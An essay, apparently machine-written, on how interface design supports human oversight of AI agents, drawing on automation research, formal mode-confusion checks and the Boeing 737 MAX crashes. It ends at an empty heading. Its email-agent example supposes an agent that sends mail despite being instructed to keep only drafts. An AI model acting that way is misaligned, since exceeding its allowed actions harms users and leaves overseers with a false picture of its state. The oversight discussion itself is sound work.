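# Human-machine interfaces and the oversight of AI systems

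## What a human-machine interface is and what an overseer needs from it

A human-machine interface is the set of parts through which a person learns what a machine is doing and changes what it does. It can be a dial and a number on a thermostat, or a wall of gauges, alarms and switches in a nuclear control room. An AI system's interface may include a chat window, a running list of the steps it has taken, a settings page, a log file and a stop button. A person who directs or corrects an AI system has few other ways to observe or control it, so the quality of human oversight depends heavily on these parts.

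The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) standard 9241-110, *Ergonomics of human-system interaction* (2020), defines a user interface as every part of an interactive system that gives the user "information and controls" for carrying out particular tasks. ISO counts documentation, help and training as parts of an interactive system where appropriate, so the manual for an AI system can fairly be read as part of its interface. The standard does not cover the specifics of safety-critical systems or AI features, so designers of AI systems have to look elsewhere for much of the detailed guidance. Puscas (2022), in *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, uses the same definition for weapons, where the interface lets an operator monitor a system and, if necessary, deactivate or override it. An operator who is far away also has sensory contact with the machine only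 through the interface.

The user gives the system its task and acts on what it does. The overseer's job is to watch the system and step in when it goes wrong. One person often has both roles.

### Information out, control in

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) describes an agent (an AI system that uses tools to act) that shares a computer with its user. It can browse the web, click through programs, run code and write documents. The user has asked it to explain how generative AI has affected the American economy since ChatGPT came out in 2022. In one version, the agent drafts a plan, the user edits it, and the two divide the work. The agent gives the user information through the plan, a shared document that fills up with findings, and a notice that a paywall has blocked an article. The user controls the agent by deleting a step, letting it skip the article,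 or taking over when it starts repeating the same search.

In the 1980s the cognitive scientist Donald Norman named the problem that can arise in each direction. The gulf of execution is the distance between what a person wants done and what the controls allow. For example, a user who wants the agent to use only government data can tick a few boxes if the interface offers a list of permitted sites, but if it offers only a chat box, the user has to type a request and hope the agent treats it as a rule. The gulf of evaluation is the distance between the state of the system and what a person can tell from the display. This gulf is wide when an icon reads "working" for twenty minutes. It is also wide when a log of four hundred clicks contains the relevant fact, but nobody will find it among the other entries.

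A person facing the gulf of evaluation needs what Mica Endsley, a human factors researcher, called situation awareness. In 1995 she divided it into three levels: perceiving the relevant facts, understanding what they mean for the task, and projecting what will happen next. A user of the research agent might perceive that it has downloaded a dataset, understand that the data stop in 2021, before ChatGPT was released, and project that every chart in the final report will fail to answer the question. The click log helps the user with perception but very little with understanding or projection. People get from perception to projection by using a mental model, their working beliefs about how the system behaves. *Ironies of Artificial Intelligence* (Endsley, 2023) adds that a person working with AI has to keep track of the task, the AI system, and how the person and the system have divided the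 work.

### Functions, degrees of freedom and limitations

A usable mental model of the research agent covers its functions, degrees of freedom and limitations. Its functions are what it can do, such as running code to analyse a dataset. Its degrees of freedom are the choices it can make and the actions it can take without further instruction, within its permissions. In one of the more independent versions that Feng and colleagues sketch, the agent itself decides which datasets to download and analyse. Its limitations are the conditions under which it fails or becomes unreliable. For example, it may cite references that do not exist.

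An agent's functions and its degrees of freedom can vary independently, though people easily confuse them. In the example, Feng and colleagues keep the model, tools and computer the same and vary only how far the agent acts without its user, so its degrees of freedom change a great deal while its functions do not. An agent that can call only a calculator has few functions but much room to act alone if it runs all day in the background with nobody watching, while an agent with dozens of tools has little such room if it asks before every step. A user who has read only the list of tools cannot tell which kind of agent is on the computer.

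Limitations are harder to learn from use. The user hears about the paywall because it stops the work, but an invented reference looks like a real one, so a user who doesn't already know that the agent invents references has no particular reason to check.

### Four conditions for effective oversight

Knowing that something is wrong does not stop it. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, start from the premise that oversight exists mainly to reduce risk, and ask what a person must have in order to do that. They arrive at four conditions, which they take to be individually necessary and jointly sufficient:

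- Epistemic access: the overseer knows enough about the situation, including what the system is doing, which interventions exist and what each would bring about.
- Causal power: the overseer can make a real difference to the system or its effects. A factory robot may need a stop button. For a tool that ranks university applicants, it may be enough that the overseer can disregard the ranking. A stop button that does not work is only a "pseudo-option".
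- Self-control: the overseer can decide on a course of action and carry it through. Exhaustion undermines this, and so does a job so dull that a normal person's mind wanders.
- Fitting intentions: the overseer wants to reduce the risk. A racist who overrides an admissions system whenever it ranks people of colour highly may meet the other three conditions in full.

On this account, the first three together make a person morally responsible, so an overseer who lacks information or working controls is hard to blame fairly when things go wrong. People in that position seem to feel that they are less to blame. In *Don't blame me* (2026), a study of simulated oversight, participants with no meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those with one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash.

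Sterz and colleagues list sixteen factors that help or hinder oversight, five of them features of technical design. Options to intervene give the overseer causal power. Explanations, readable inputs and outputs, and a preselection of cases to review give epistemic access, and a system that the overseer can adjust gives some of both. In their classification, none of the five contributes to self-control or fitting intentions, which depend on factors such as training, motivation and job design. The classification is based on reasoning, not measurement, and probably separates technical design from self-control and intentions a little too sharply. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025) grants that designers may be unable to stop an overseer with bad intentions, but suggests that satisfying work makes good intentions more likely.

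*What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (Faas, Dargasz and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-month field study of eight tutors on a university statistics course. The tutors reviewed the chat logs of an AI learning assistant that 159 students used, and each gave feedback on at least five conversations a week. They found the task repetitive. Towards the end of the term the researchers made six changes to the interface, and two clearly helped. A filter for choosing conversations made the work more stimulating, and a feature for sharing cases gave the tutors a sense of community. The tutors remained unsure whether their interventions mattered, and they had grounds for doubt, since the course used their collected feedback to update the model only once. The researchers acknowledge that eight tutors are too few for statistical tests. In this case, the better interface could hold the tutors'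 interest but could not give them causal power that the course had not set up.

Automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's output even when other evidence contradicts it, threatens several of the conditions. It is most likely with a system that works well. Sterz and colleagues point out that it is rational for people to turn their attention elsewhere when using such a system. If nothing bad happens for a while, people learn to be careless. They stop looking for contrary evidence, and eventually they may stop trying to do the job. The order in which an interface presents information can make the bias worse. A judge who sees a high risk score before forming a view of the defendant tends to notice the facts that fit the score.

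### In the loop, on the loop, and after the fact

What the interface must provide also depends on the person's role in the system's decisions. Writers on AI speak loosely of a human "in the loop" or "on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, propose a test to distinguish the two. A person is in the loop if the process cannot produce an effective output without that person's contribution. A person is on the loop if the process runs by default and the person can prevent, change or override the result. When the research agent cannot open a database until the user types a password, the user is in the loop for that step. When the agent picks its own datasets while the user watches and can pause it, the user is on the loop for that choice. By this test, a system that acts only if the human approves differs in kind from one that acts unless the human vetoes in time, because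 only the second will act while the person is away. An older and influential scale of automation places the two at adjacent levels, as if the second were only slightly more automatic.

What an overseer can change also depends on when the review happens. In live review, the person can stop an individual output before it takes effect. In after-the-fact review, such as a weekly reading of logs, the person can change only what the system does later. A review hours after the system makes a decision still counts as live if the decision has not yet taken effect, as when a bank holds a batch of automated decisions overnight and releases them once an employee has read them. The statistics tutors did after-the-fact review, so a student had already received any bad answer by the time a tutor read it. Baum and Laux add a third mode, in which a person sets limits before the system runs. For example, a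 driver cannot supervise emergency braking as it happens, but someone can adjust beforehand how sensitive the brakes are.

Baum and Laux also argue that oversight proper, including the effective oversight that Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires, belongs on the loop. In their view, someone who must click "approve" on every output and does so from habit is a component of the process and oversees nothing. They are right about habitual clicking, but their argument is less clearly true of approval gates in general, since an approver who reads each case, understands it and sometimes refuses appears to satisfy all four conditions above. Baum and Laux allow one person to hold both positions, though they warn that running a process makes it harder to judge from a distance. *Challenges of Human Oversight*, a report by Langer, Dachselt and colleagues on a 2025 research seminar, includes a legal overview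 that counts approval of outputs among the kinds of human involvement that serve the same goals.

For agents, Feng and colleagues offer a finer scale. It has five levels of autonomy, each named after the role left to the user.

| Level | User's role | What the agent does | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | Helps when asked; may suggest actions but does not take them unapproved | Plans and runs the whole task |
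| 2 | Collaborator | Plans and works alongside the user | Edits the plan, divides the tasks, changes the agent's work, takes over at any time |
| 3 | Consultant | Leads the work and asks for expertise and preferences | Comments, requests changes, pauses the agent; may have no way to take over |
| 4 | Approver | Works alone until it meets an obstacle or a consequential action | Supplies passwords, approves or refuses |
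| 5 | Observer | Plans and decides everything | Reads activity logs; can press an emergency off-switch |

These are design sketches, and Feng and colleagues report no experiment with them, but they suggest a way to measure an agent's level. An evaluator lets the agent attempt a set of tasks alone, adds user involvement round by round until it succeeds often enough, and records the least involvement that was sufficient. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026), a scheme for sorting an organisation's own agents by risk, adopts the five levels and calls for stricter governance at the higher ones. The last column of the table gets shorter on the way down, which makes information more important. An observer can only decide whether to press the switch, and must do so from the logs. Feng and colleagues leave open what monitoring tools would make that possible.

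### The ironies of automation

In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) argued that the person's job in process plants and on flight decks gets harder further down the table. Designers automate the tasks they know how to specify and leave the rest to the operator, who mostly watches and takes over when something breaks.

Taking over is hard because the process is already misbehaving, so the operator needs more skill than usual but has had less practice. Experienced operators bring a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while beginners make it swing back and forth around the target. An expert who has only watched for some years may have become a beginner again. An operator who answers an alarm also doesn't know what the plant has been doing. Bainbridge notes that manual operators would come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process.

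Monitoring is also difficult. Bainbridge cites vigilance studies in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Making operators keep a log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper problem is that if engineers installed the computer because it decides better than the operator, the operator cannot check its decisions in real time and can judge at most whether they look acceptable. Bainbridge concludes that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment in operator training.

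Her paper is a short argument based on studies of industrial plants, and some of its points apply to AI agents more than others. For someone supervising an AI research assistant, losing the timing needed for manual control hardly matters, but having to reconstruct what the agent has done over the past three hours before deciding whether to stop it matters a good deal.

Endsley explicitly extends the argument to AI. She derives an "automation conundrum" from three decades of research: the more automation a system has, and the more reliable it is, the less likely its overseers are to notice critical information and take over in time. One review she cites found 26 accidents at major airlines between 1972 and 2013 in which pilots struggled to understand what the automation was doing. She adds five ironies specific to AI. The first, that AI is still not very intelligent, relies on the ChatGPT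 of early 2023 and is now badly dated. The other four do not depend on AI being weak. She argues that as systems become more capable and adaptive, people find it harder to understand them, compensate for their failures, and find their limits and biases. As systems speak more naturally, people also find it harder to judge how far to trust them.

The point about compensation has the most evidence. People who know they have lost track of a situation slow down and look harder, but people are bad at recognizing when this has happened. A meta-analysis of 37 studies found a very weak correlation between people's measured situation awareness and their own estimate of it. In a survey of Tesla drivers, 46% believed Autopilot improved their awareness, and 45% reported that it made them more complacent.

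The irony about natural speech is the most directly relevant to interfaces. People judge how much to believe information by where it came from, how recent it is and whether anything conflicts with it. A fluent answer in a chat window can leave out all of these cues. Endsley cites a test in which ChatGPT produced false narratives on 80 of 100 known misinformation topics, in the same confident tone it used for everything else. That figure is for a chatbot from early 2023, but a well-written paragraph from a newer one still lacks these cues unless someone has designed the interface to show them.

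## Why a user needs a correct model of the system

No interface can show everything, so designers need some way to decide which facts about a system its user cannot do without.

A user choosing between actions, such as clicking a button or leaving it alone, has to predict what each would do. The effect usually depends on the system's state. Pressing a car's accelerator, for example, moves the car forwards in one gear and backwards in another. If two states call for different actions and the user cannot tell them apart, the user will act the same way in both and be wrong in at least one. Together, the display and the user's mental model must therefore distinguish any two states in which the right action differs.

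A user's mental model can supply some of the information that a display leaves out, because people remember what they have done. A driver who has just put the car into reverse knows it without a light on the dashboard. But this works only as long as the gear never changes by itself. If a machine changes state automatically and the display doesn't reveal the change, even a user with a perfect memory can't rely on it to know the current state.

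By this argument, a user needs much less than complete knowledge of the system. An interface can show two states as identical if they require the same action from the user now and would still do so after any later events. Which states meet this condition depends on the task. Someone who wants a research agent to finish by noon may not need to know which of two search engines it uses, but someone who has to keep a client's name away from one of them does.

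### An email agent with two modes

Suppose an email agent writes replies for a user. When the user clicks "Finish", the agent saves the reply in the drafts folder if it is in draft mode and sends it if it is in send mode. The agent starts each session in draft mode and switches to send mode by itself when it reaches a conversation the user has already written in. The status line reads "working" in both modes, and the help page describes "Finish" as the button that saves a draft.

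| What happens | Actual state of the agent | What the user believes |
|---|---|---|
| The session starts | Draft mode | "Finish" will save a draft |
| The user clicks "Finish" in draft mode | Draft saved | Draft saved |
| The agent switches by itself | Send mode | "Finish" will save a draft |
| The user clicks "Finish" in send mode | Reply sent | Draft saved |

The user's beliefs match the agent's state in the first two rows but not in the last two. A better help page would not fix this. A user who knows that both modes exist, but not the rule for switching, can predict only that the click will either save or send the reply.

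Showing the mode in the status line removes the fault. If the line reads "working, drafts only" in one mode and "working, will send" in the other, the automatic switch changes the label, the user's belief changes with it, and all four rows agree. The label has to match the agent's real state when the user clicks. If it refreshes only every ten seconds, the fault returns for up to ten seconds after each switch.

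The designer could also remove the difference instead of displaying it, by making "Finish" always save a draft and adding a separate button for sending. The user could then safely ignore the mode, because it would no longer change what any click does.

The original fault may rarely show up. If 99 out of 100 clicks happen in draft mode, the user's wrong model predicts the result correctly 99 times, and the user has little reason to doubt it until the first unintended message goes out.

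### Checking the machine against the user's model

Asaf Degani of NASA and Michael Heymann of the Technion in Israel turned this kind of reasoning into a method in *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction* (2002). Mode errors have contributed to aircraft accidents, and the two applied their method to a modern autopilot. Their paper *On abstractions and simplifications in the design of human-automation interfaces* describes the method's four parts. The machine model lists the machine's states and the events, user-triggered or automatic, that move it from one to another. The task specification groups the states into classes that the user has to keep apart. The interface determines which events the user can see. The user model describes how the machine behaves according to the interface, the manual and the training. This is the model an ideal reader of the manual would have, so an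 analyst can write it down without knowing what a real user thinks.

The analyst then runs the machine model and the user model side by side. Starting from the first state of each, the analyst follows every event that the machine allows:

- If the interface shows the event, both models move.
- If the interface hides the event, only the machine model moves.
- If the interface uses one signal for several events, the user model moves on the signal without any information about which event caused it.

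This produces a combined model of every pair of machine state and user-model state that can occur together. The table for the email agent is a tiny example of such a model. The analyst checks the pairs for faults, and a computer can do the same for machines with far too many states to check by hand.

Degani and Heymann (2007), in *Toward Automatic Generation of User Interfaces*, name three faults:

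- In an error state, the interface indicates that the machine is in one mode when it is in another. The email agent in send mode is an example, because everything the user has seen and read points to draft mode.
- In a restricting state, the user can trigger a mode change that the interface and the user model leave out. The email agent would have one if a keyboard shortcut turned on send mode and neither the screen nor the help page mentioned it.
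- In an augmenting state, the interface or manual offers the user a change that the machine will not carry out. An "Undo send" button that stays on the screen after the message has left the server would be an example.

The names of these states have changed over time. Heymann and Degani's earlier report, which summarises the original method, lists only error states and blocking states. In a blocking state, the machine can make a change that the interface monitors but that is missing from the user model. The 2007 paper also requires that the same user action in the same displayed mode always lead to the same next mode. Breaking this rule is a frequent cause of error states.

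The report's main example is a vehicle transmission with eight internal states, three in low gear, two in medium and three in high. The driver changes gears with a lever, and the transmission changes states within a gear automatically, depending on factors such as torque and road speed. One proposed interface shows only "low", "medium" and "high", the three things the driver cares about. A driver who sees "low" cannot tell whether pushing the lever up will give medium or high gear, because the first and second low states lead to medium and the third leads to high. All the other lever movements are predictable.

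An alternative interface divides "low" into "low-1", where the lever should shift the transmission to medium, and "low-2", where it should shift it to high. The label must change exactly when the transmission moves between the second and third low states. If the label changed one step early, a driver in the second low state would expect high gear and get medium.

### What the display can leave out

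The same method can also find information that the user doesn't need. Degani and Heymann allow two internal states to share a display if both belong to the same class in the task specification, the user has the same actions available in both, and any sequence of events starting from the two states leads to pairs of states that also meet the first two conditions. The last condition rules out states that seem equivalent now but will later require different actions.

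The worked example has 18 internal states and 42 transitions. A program compares all 153 pairs of states, step by step, and marks the pairs that the user must be able to tell apart. It then groups states that the user doesn't need to tell apart. The resulting user model has only 6 modes and 12 transitions, but it still lets the user identify the current class and predict where each action will lead. An interface can therefore be much simpler than the machine without misleading the user about the task.

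The method does not choose the best interface. In this example two different groupings would have worked, and Degani and Heymann leave the choice between them to engineering judgement and knowledge of human factors. They also point out that some information is useful even when the test does not require it. Car makers generally do not announce the gear changes an automatic transmission makes in drive, and drivers manage without this information, but airline pilots sometimes demand feedback about internal changes in the autopilot. A common solution is to make a mode label blink while the change happens. The method also does not cover wording, colour or position on the screen, so an interface that passes every check can still be hard to read.

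*Using Formal Verification to Evaluate Human-Automation Interaction*, a review by Bolton, Bass and Siminiceanu, describes a case in which a formal check found a fault in a medical device. Campos and Harrison built a model of an infusion pump, which delivers medicine into a vein. Any of three messages on the top line of the pump's screen signalled that medicine was flowing. They used a program to check that one of these messages appeared whenever the pump was delivering medicine, and at no other time. The program found a sequence in which pressing a function key replaced the top line with another message while the medicine kept flowing. Because the program searched every combination in the model, finding the fault did not depend on a tester happening to press that key at that moment.

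A failed check of this sort does not prove that a nurse would be confused, because the model includes the pump but not the nurse. Other researchers also model what the operator believes, but this is difficult. Bolton and colleagues cite Norman's observation that real mental models are incomplete, unstable and hard for people to run in their heads. For example, a user may remember only four of the six modes described in a machine's manual. Denis Javaux tried to account for this by modeling an operator who starts out knowing everything about the system, then letting rarely used knowledge decay. In his autopilot example, the decayed knowledge led to mode confusion only under rare operating conditions, where pilots also get the least practice.

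Size is another limit. Ten independent on/off settings give 1,024 combinations, and thirty give more than a billion. Some methods can search large models without visiting each state separately, but most of the systems in the review are small or heavily simplified. A check on a simplified model can miss a fault in the real device.

### Observability

Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems that change over time, has a related idea. The engineer Rudolf Kálmán called a system observable if a person who sees only its outputs can work out its full internal state. In the simplest case, a short calculation shows whether a system is observable.

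The state of a train moving along a straight track at constant speed consists of two numbers, its position p and its speed v. At each time step, p becomes p + v and v stays the same.

If the only display shows speed, a user cannot distinguish a train at kilometre 10 from one at kilometre 500 when both move 3 kilometres per step. However long the user watches, both trains produce the readings 3, 3, 3. If the only display shows position, a user who sees the readings 10 and then 13 can work out that the train is at kilometre 13 and moving 3 kilometres per step.

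In the general test, each reading is a weighted sum of the starting position and starting speed. The weights for each reading form a row, and the rank is the number of rows that carry independent information. Since the state has two unknowns, the rank must be 2.

| Display | First reading | Second reading | Rows of weights | Rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Speed only | v | v | (0, 1) and (0, 1) | 1 |
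| Position only | p | p + v | (1, 0) and (1, 1) | 2 |

Further readings would not help the person with the speed display, since each adds another copy of the same row.

A user can work out the speed from position readings of 10 and 13 only if they know that position increases by the speed at each step. In this example, that knowledge is the user's mental model. Engineers build programs called state observers, which run a copy of the system's rules and use the readings to correct that copy. A person with a good mental model does something like this informally when watching a machine.

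Observability can be a stricter requirement than the user's task calls for. The speed display fails the test, but it shows what a driver needs to stay under a speed limit. A driver who has to stop at a platform also needs position. Observability can also be too weak a requirement, because it assumes that whoever reads the display remembers every value and calculates perfectly. A train that displayed only its position would pass the test, but its driver would have to keep comparing readings to work out the speed.

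### Do people with sounder models get better results?

The argument so far shows what a user needs to choose reliably, but not that explaining a system to people makes them better at using it. *Tell Me More?* (Kulesza, Stumpf and colleagues, 2012) tested whether it does, using an internet radio service called AuPair. Listeners could start a station with an artist's name, rate songs, and tell the system which kinds of music to prefer or avoid.

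Sixty-two people took part for five days, only one of whom reported any familiarity with computer science. The researchers randomly assigned 32 of them to a 15-minute tutorial on using the controls. The other 30 received the same tutorial and another 15 minutes on how the system chose songs, including how it judged two artists to be similar and where it got its descriptions of them. Six multiple-choice questions then measured how sound each person's mental model was. For each question, participants read a goal, such as hearing more artists like the Beatles, and chose which of four actions would best achieve it. Confident answers counted for more, and scores could range from −24 to +24.

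The people who received the longer tutorial scored higher on understanding of the system on the first day and were still ahead on the fifth, and they reported no more mental effort than the others. Neither group's average score changed significantly over the five days, so using the radio did not teach people what the longer tutorial had. The group with the basic tutorial nevertheless became more confident that they understood the system. Their average rating rose from 4.5 to 5.25 out of 7, close to the 5.3 of the group that understood it better.

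The evidence that this understanding led to better results is much weaker. People who had the longer tutorial were not significantly more satisfied with their playlists, and the soundness of a person's model at the end of the study did not predict satisfaction. People whose models improved more in soundness during the five days were more likely to feel that adjusting the station was worth the effort, but improvement explained only 7% of the variation in answers. The link between improvement and satisfaction narrowly missed the usual threshold for statistical significance (p = 0.053), although the abstract describes the people who improved most as "significantly more likely" to get the recommender working to their satisfaction.

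These links also come from a set of nine tests, four of which reached significance. Three of those four had p-values between 0.03 and 0.05, which is weak evidence when so many tests could have produced a false positive. The fourth showed only that people who found the effort worthwhile were also more satisfied.

The direction of cause is also uncertain, since people who made more adjustments may have learned from making them. Kulesza and colleagues respond that adjustments correlated with improvement only in the group with the longer tutorial (0.39, against 0.01 in the other group). But with groups this small, the gap between those correlations could easily be due to chance (p is about 0.13 on a standard test).

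This is somewhat awkward for the argument, because the six questions measured whether people could predict what their actions would do, which is the knowledge the argument says they need. The measure of success may be part of the explanation. Each person judged playlists drawn from a library of about 5,300 artists, and some complained that it lacked the music they wanted, which a better understanding of the system could not fix. The stakes were also low. A wrong adjustment to a radio station leads to a bad song or two, while a wrong click in the email agent sends a message that the user cannot take back. The study gives good evidence that a short explanation can produce a sounder model that lasts for days, but little evidence that the sounder model improves results when mistakes do little harm.

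### Lifts and telephones

People use lifts and telephones every day without knowing how they work, which seems to show that a user doesn't need a correct model of the system.

Lift passengers don't know how the mechanism works, but they can predict that pressing 5 will take them to the fifth floor, and an arrow above the door shows whether the lift is about to go the wrong way first. Kulesza and colleagues call this a functional mental model, as opposed to a structural one, which covers how and why a system works. For the argument here, users need only predict the behaviour that matters to their choices, and a functional model can be enough for that. Lift designers have also made the task easy by normally keeping the doors shut while the lift moves, so passengers don't have to know whether it is safe to step out between floors.

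Telephones support the objection less well. Bolton and colleagues describe a fault that Jan Bredereke found by using a formal model of a telephone system. A caller is talking to someone who needs emergency help, puts that person on hold, dials the emergency number and gets advice that the person needs immediately. The caller then tries to put the emergency operator on hold to pass the advice on, but the system doesn't allow emergency calls to be put on hold. After years of successful calls, the caller expects the hold function to work on every call. In Degani and Heymann's terms this is close to an augmenting state, because the caller counts on an action that isn't available. The caller needs to know that emergency calls can't be put on hold, but doesn't need to know how telephone exchanges work.

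Ordinary use rarely requires a structural model, but a functional model may not be enough when something goes wrong. Kulesza and colleagues point out that knowing how to use a computer does not enable a person to repair one that won't switch on. An overseer's job consists largely of handling such failures, so an overseer may need to know more about the mechanism than a user who can call for help.

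### Systems without a short list of states

Degani and Heymann's method assumes a machine that always responds the same way to the same event in the same state. A system that learns from data may have no short list of states, and its behaviour can change as it learns. A project description from the Hasso Plattner Institute in Germany raises this problem for devices such as learning thermostats. The project, led by James Landay, starts from the observation that even designers struggle to predict how such a system will behave over time, which makes it hard to devise any model to present to users.

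A user cannot have an exact and complete model of a large language model, because an agent built on one may respond differently to two requests that look equivalent to the user. But the user still has to choose what to do, and will choose badly if two situations call for different actions and look the same. The user therefore needs a model that predicts what the agent is likely to do. For example, a user who knows that an agent usually summarises contracts well but often gets the dates wrong can check the dates.

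The exact method still applies to the ordinary software around the learned model. This software typically controls which tools the agent can call, which accounts it can open, whether it is running or paused, and whether its actions take effect at once or wait for approval. These settings can be listed, and a program can check every combination of a modest number of them. The user does not have to track them all. If twenty settings together determine whether anything can leave the computer without the user's approval, a single indicator showing whether that is possible may be enough.

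There is an important difference between a state that the software enforces and one that the model has only been asked to maintain. Suppose the email agent's draft mode is just a sentence in its instructions asking it not to send anything. The agent may comply nearly every time, but it can still send mail, and when it does, the label "drafts only" is wrong. If the software withholds the send function in draft mode, the label is correct whatever text the model produces.

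## Telling users what a system does, what it is free to do and where it fails

People form much of their mental model of a system before it does anything for them, from the product's name, the manual, the training and the settings page. A good display can correct some wrong beliefs later, but a warning about a function means little to someone who has never heard of it. Two Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed after the model entered service in 2017, and the crew in the first crash encountered a function they had never heard of.

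### A function missing from the manual

The function was the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), described in *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019), the inquiry into the first crash by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee. MCAS operated only when a pilot was flying by hand with the wing flaps retracted. If the angle of attack (the angle at which the wings meet the oncoming air) rose too far, MCAS pushed the nose down by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, a movable surface on the tail.

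Four details of the original version turned out to matter:

- On any one flight, MCAS used only one of the aircraft's two angle-of-attack sensors.
- Each activation could move the stabiliser by up to 2.5 degrees. Boeing had first set the limit at 0.6 degrees and raised it after flight tests. The stabiliser could travel only 4.2 degrees in the nose-down direction, so two activations without correction were enough to reach the end.
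- Pilots could stop or reverse the movement with the electric trim switches on the control wheel. If the sensor still indicated a high angle five seconds later, MCAS activated again.
- Pulling back on the control column normally interrupts a nose-down movement of the stabiliser. It did not interrupt MCAS.

The flight manuals and training covered none of this. In discussions that began in March 2016, Boeing proposed leaving MCAS out of the crew operations manual and the list of differences between the MAX and earlier 737s. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) agreed.

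Boeing had reasons for not describing MCAS in the pilots' manual. The system worked without pilot input, and Boeing did not expect crews to encounter it in normal operation. Pilots already had a checklist for a "runaway stabiliser", one that moves when it shouldn't. The checklist ends with two cutout switches that disconnect the stabiliser's motor. Under US rules, manufacturers are also supposed to keep manuals free of information that has no direct bearing on airworthiness or that concerns things the crew can't control.

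This reasoning resembles Degani and Heymann's rule that an interface may show two states as identical if they require the same action. If pilots should use the cutout switches whether the cause is a broken motor or MCAS, they don't need to know which it is. But they still have to recognise that they are in one of those states, and a false MCAS activation did not look like a typical runaway, in which the stabiliser keeps moving. MCAS stopped when the pilot used the trim switches, did nothing for five seconds and then started again. The pilots' usual actions also had different effects. Pulling back on the column no longer stopped the stabiliser, and a short press on the trim switches reset MCAS, so it could activate again before the pilot had undone the previous movement.

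### The two crashes

On 28 October 2018, an engineer in Denpasar, Indonesia, fitted a replacement angle-of-attack sensor to a Lion Air 737 MAX. The sensor's readings were about 21 degrees too high, most likely because a repair shop had calibrated it wrongly. On the next flight, to Jakarta, the captain's control column began shaking just after take-off to warn of a stall, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down once the flaps were up. It took the crew 3 minutes and 40 seconds, and 12 MCAS activations, to use the cutout switches. They then flew on to Jakarta and landed safely. KNKT notes that the captain had discussed replacing the sensor with the engineer, which may have helped him identify the problem. In the aircraft's log, the crew did not mention the stall warning or their use of the runaway stabiliser checklist.

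The next morning, a different crew flew the same aircraft as Lion Air flight 610. The captain kept control for several minutes by trimming the nose back up after each activation. He then handed over to the first officer without mentioning how much trimming the aircraft needed, and the first officer's inputs were too small to undo the activations. By the end, the force on the column had reached 103 pounds, against a regulatory limit of 75, and the aircraft was still descending. All 189 people on board died.

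Boeing's safety analysis had assumed that pilots would respond to a fault within three seconds and then trim away the force on the column. The captains of both Lion Air flights pulled back on the column within about three seconds of the first activation. But according to KNKT, the crews were reacting to the heavy column, not to MCAS, and they did not consistently trim the force away. Knowing about MCAS beforehand may not have made diagnosis fast. A US House of Representatives committee found that one of Boeing's test pilots took more than 10 seconds to diagnose and respond to a false activation in a simulator, according to Business Jet Traveler.

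Boeing also meant the display to show the message "AOA DISAGREE" when the two angle-of-attack sensors differed by at least 10 degrees for 10 seconds. New aircraft of the previous 737 generation had included this message since 2006. On the MAX, the software linked the message to an optional angle-of-attack indicator that only about 20% of airlines had chosen. Lion Air had not chosen it, so the message never appeared. Boeing found the mistake in 2017, within months of the first deliveries, decided that it did not affect safety, and planned to correct it in 2020. According to Fierce Electronics' *Boeing allowed “culture of concealment” in 737 MAX design, report says*, the House committee found that Boeing did not acknowledge the fault until after the Lion Air crash.

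A missing alert can be worse when the user doesn't know it is missing. Pilots who had flown the previous generation of the Boeing 737 could reasonably assume that the sensors agreed when the display showed no disagreement message. Most MAX aircraft lacked a working alert, so the message would not have appeared even if the sensors disagreed.

It is less clear that the message would have saved flight 610. Its checklist contained no actions for pilots, and Boeing regarded the message as supplementary information. KNKT believes the message's absence made diagnosis harder for the pilots. Its more specific argument is that the first crew would probably have recorded the message in the log, and engineers following the repair instructions for it would have compared the sensors' values.

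Less than five months after the first crash, on 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302 crashed six minutes after take-off, killing all 157 people on board. By then Boeing had sent airlines a bulletin directing pilots to the runaway stabiliser procedure if a false angle-of-attack reading caused nose-down trim. The Ethiopian Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau's *Investigation Report on Accident to the B737-MAX8 Reg. ET-AVJ* (2022) blamed repeated nose-down inputs from MCAS, triggered by a single faulty sensor. American and French investigators harshly criticised that report, according to AviationPros' *Final Report on Boeing 737 Max Crash Sparks Dispute Over Pilot Error* (2023). Whether or not the crew made errors, a bulletin naming the correct procedure was not enough to prevent a second crash.

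### What better information could have fixed

*The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), a report by the Democratic staff of the House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure, concludes that no single failure caused the crashes. Some of the failures concerned what pilots knew or could see, but others would have remained even if the manual had been perfect.

| Fault | Could better information have fixed it? |
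|---|---|
| Manuals and training left out MCAS | Yes |
| The sensor disagreement message was inactive on most aircraft | Yes, though pilots also needed a checklist that gave them something to do |
| Pulling back on the column did not stop MCAS | Partly: pilots could have learned to use the switches instead |
| MCAS relied on a single sensor | No |
| MCAS could activate repeatedly, by up to 2.5 degrees each time | No: pilots could have learned to counter it, but only by acting correctly under pressure |

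In its statement on the Indonesian report, Boeing also listed its changes to MCAS separately from the new manuals and training. It said MCAS would activate only if both sensors agreed, would activate only once in response to a false reading, and would never move the stabiliser further than a pilot could override with the column.

The first Lion Air flight is the best evidence that missing knowledge mattered. Its crew had the same aircraft, faulty sensor and manuals as the crew of flight 610, and survived by using a control that both crews had. Comparing two flights cannot isolate the effect of knowledge, because the crews also differed in skill and coordination, and the first had help from an off-duty pilot. KNKT therefore claims only that telling pilots about MCAS would have increased their chances.

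The case suggests a test for deciding whether to leave a function of an AI system out of the documentation. Even if the function works in the background when everything goes well, the designer has to ask what the user will see if it acts on false information, and whether the user's usual response will still work. For example, the designer of a coding agent might consider its automatic restoring of deleted files too minor to mention. A user who deletes a file containing a password, and finds it back a minute later, may then delete it again and again without knowing which setting to change.

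### Names and statements of ability

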